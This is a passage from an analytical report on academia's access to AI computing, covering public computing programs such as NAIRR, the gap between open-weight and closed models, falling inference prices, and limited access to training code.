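| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

On this evidence, the top universities gained almost as much as the companies, and lower-ranked universities lost. The sector charts in the AI Index can't show this because they put all universities in one category.

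The method measures the effect of deep learning as a whole, which increased demand for skilled researchers and large datasets as well as chips. The evidence about computing specifically comes from an analysis of the papers' wording, and Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence to computing only "in part". Their data predate most of the open-weight models that academics now use. They concluded that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud", a shared computing service for academics.

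Besiroglu and colleagues base their case on academia's falling share of the models that use the most computing. They worry mainly about losing independent scrutiny. Companies have commercial reasons not to publish their models' flaws, and customers and regulators often can't judge the risks themselves. Academics, especially those with tenure, can criticize a product without endangering their jobs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite reports that Google forced out a researcher over a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.

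They also found signs that computing affects what academics study. Across 25 areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in computing-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. This is only a correlation, and companies may have hired academics away from the same areas. Another of their figures can support either side. NeurIPS conference papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Academics could do a lot of research on a company's model, but the company's decision to release it helped determine what they studied.

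Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public computing for research that companies are likely to neglect, such as work on safety or on models for neglected tropical diseases. They also recommend outside audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets researchers study a model under controlled conditions. Both could improve scrutiny even if universities never built another leading model.

### Public computing in the United States

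The main US program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers and teachers with computing, data and models from government, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a long-term program, with $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, the center's director, said that wider access could enable discoveries "that might otherwise remain out of reach".

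The money pays for coordination, a shared website, training and user support, not a large new computer, so it isn't directly comparable to what companies spend on chips. A program that spreads its resources across hundreds of teams is also better suited to using and studying models than to building a leading one.

No law yet makes NAIRR permanent, but the CREATE AI Act would. When two House members reintroduced it in 2025, the Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that it faced new political obstacles in Washington. The House Science Committee nevertheless approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026. As of early September, that vote was the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a Senate version in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew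 Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft with its own section on NAIRR, may offer another route.

The committee's summary of the bill and NSF's announcement of the center both argue from researchers' need for computing and data, and neither cites universities' share of notable models. That need is a better basis for the policy, because surveys of the computing and data academics can use measure the shortage directly, while a model count also reflects citation delays and Epoch AI's selection rules.

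Stanford HAI has argued for public computing. In 2020 its co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called for a national research cloud, and in 2021 the institute published a white paper called *Building a National AI Research Resource*. Stanford's own researchers could benefit from such a program, which is a reason to check the institute's headline conclusions against the charts. It doesn't make the figures wrong, since the model data come from Epoch AI. One of Stanford HAI's claims, that the jobs of new PhDs challenge the idea of a brain drain, also weakens the case for public support.

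### The case that AI is spreading

The opposing side relies on open-weight models and falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

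This test sets a low bar for open models, counting one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring a higher estimated score increases the average gap to six months. The index also leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, including unreleased ones, so the gap between what academics can download and what the leading companies use internally may be longer.

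Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| What the estimate covers | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, early 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
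| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Models that run on one gaming chip, August 2025 | 6–12 | Epoch AI |

The longer gap on private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models tune them to the public tests. For a scientist with a new problem, six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the gap than four. Even so, a gap of less than a year is small compared with the gap in computing. The gaming chip in the last row cost less than $2,500, which many research groups could afford.

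Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The two measures can differ because some models use far more tokens than others to answer the same question. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both *The Price of Progress* and the study by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two sides' figures come partly from the same researcher.

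These figures describe the price of a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent improvement on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods help mainly by letting models produce longer outputs, which keeps the cost of use high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability still falls fast. Both can be true, because last year's capability can become cheap while the newest remains expensive. A university with little money can therefore use strong models, but it usually can't afford to use the latest ones for large amounts of work.

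### Does catching up take less computing?

Epoch AI's data suggest that matching an earlier leading model can take far less computing than building it did. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, about 86 times as much. Epoch AI grades its confidence in these estimates as Likely and Speculative, respectively. Large errors in opposite directions could erase the difference, but that is unlikely.

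At 40% utilization, the 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities could do the training computation for Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days. Four A100s would need about 370 years. A national system could therefore bring universities closer to the leaders than the earlier comparison with Llama 2-70B suggests. But Moonshot, the model's developer, also needed experiments and experienced engineers, and developers that follow the leaders can learn from the leaders' published methods or model outputs.

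Researchers can also contribute ideas without building a leading model. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett cataloged 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. A developer limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of them.

Eight chips is the top of the typical range in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey of academics, although few respondents had access to H100s. Barnett was studying whether limits on computing would slow AI progress, so his result shows what a small group could have developed rather than what universities did develop. He also found that, among innovations that needed substantial computing, the amount required was doubling each year. An idea that works in a small model still needs testing at full scale, which usually requires a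 company's hardware.

### Access without inspection

The figures on openness fit the concentration case better. In 2025, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, according to Stanford HAI. An API lets users send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Users can test how the model behaves, but they can't examine its parameters, and the developer can change or withdraw it.

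Developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code and made the code open source for only four. Even if all 45 API models are among those 80, at least 35 of the other 50 models also lacked training code. A downloadable model without its training code can be useful for experiments, but researchers can't fully check how its developers made it. Stanford HAI argues that this makes it harder to reproduce results, audit models and test companies' safety claims. The list of notable models favors companies, but this is less of a problem here than it would be in a survey of all AI research, because prominent models most need outside scrutiny.

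Open access also depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the models academics used most in the papers collected by Hao and colleagues, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available through an API. Alibaba released the parameters of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists its later Qwen 3.6 Plus under API access.

One alternative comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that publishes training data and code along with its models. Stanford HAI calls Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But Stanford HAI's chart of one mathematics test shows 78.1% for OLMo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, which means OLMo got three times as many answers wrong. The models may be closer on other tests, but this result doesn't support the idea that better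 data can generally make up for a much smaller model.

OLMo is still the better choice for some research. Someone studying how training data affect a model's behavior needs to see the data, which a higher-scoring closed model doesn't allow. Academics can use and inspect OLMo, but it doesn't raise academia's count in the sector charts because its developer, Ai2, is neither a university nor a company.
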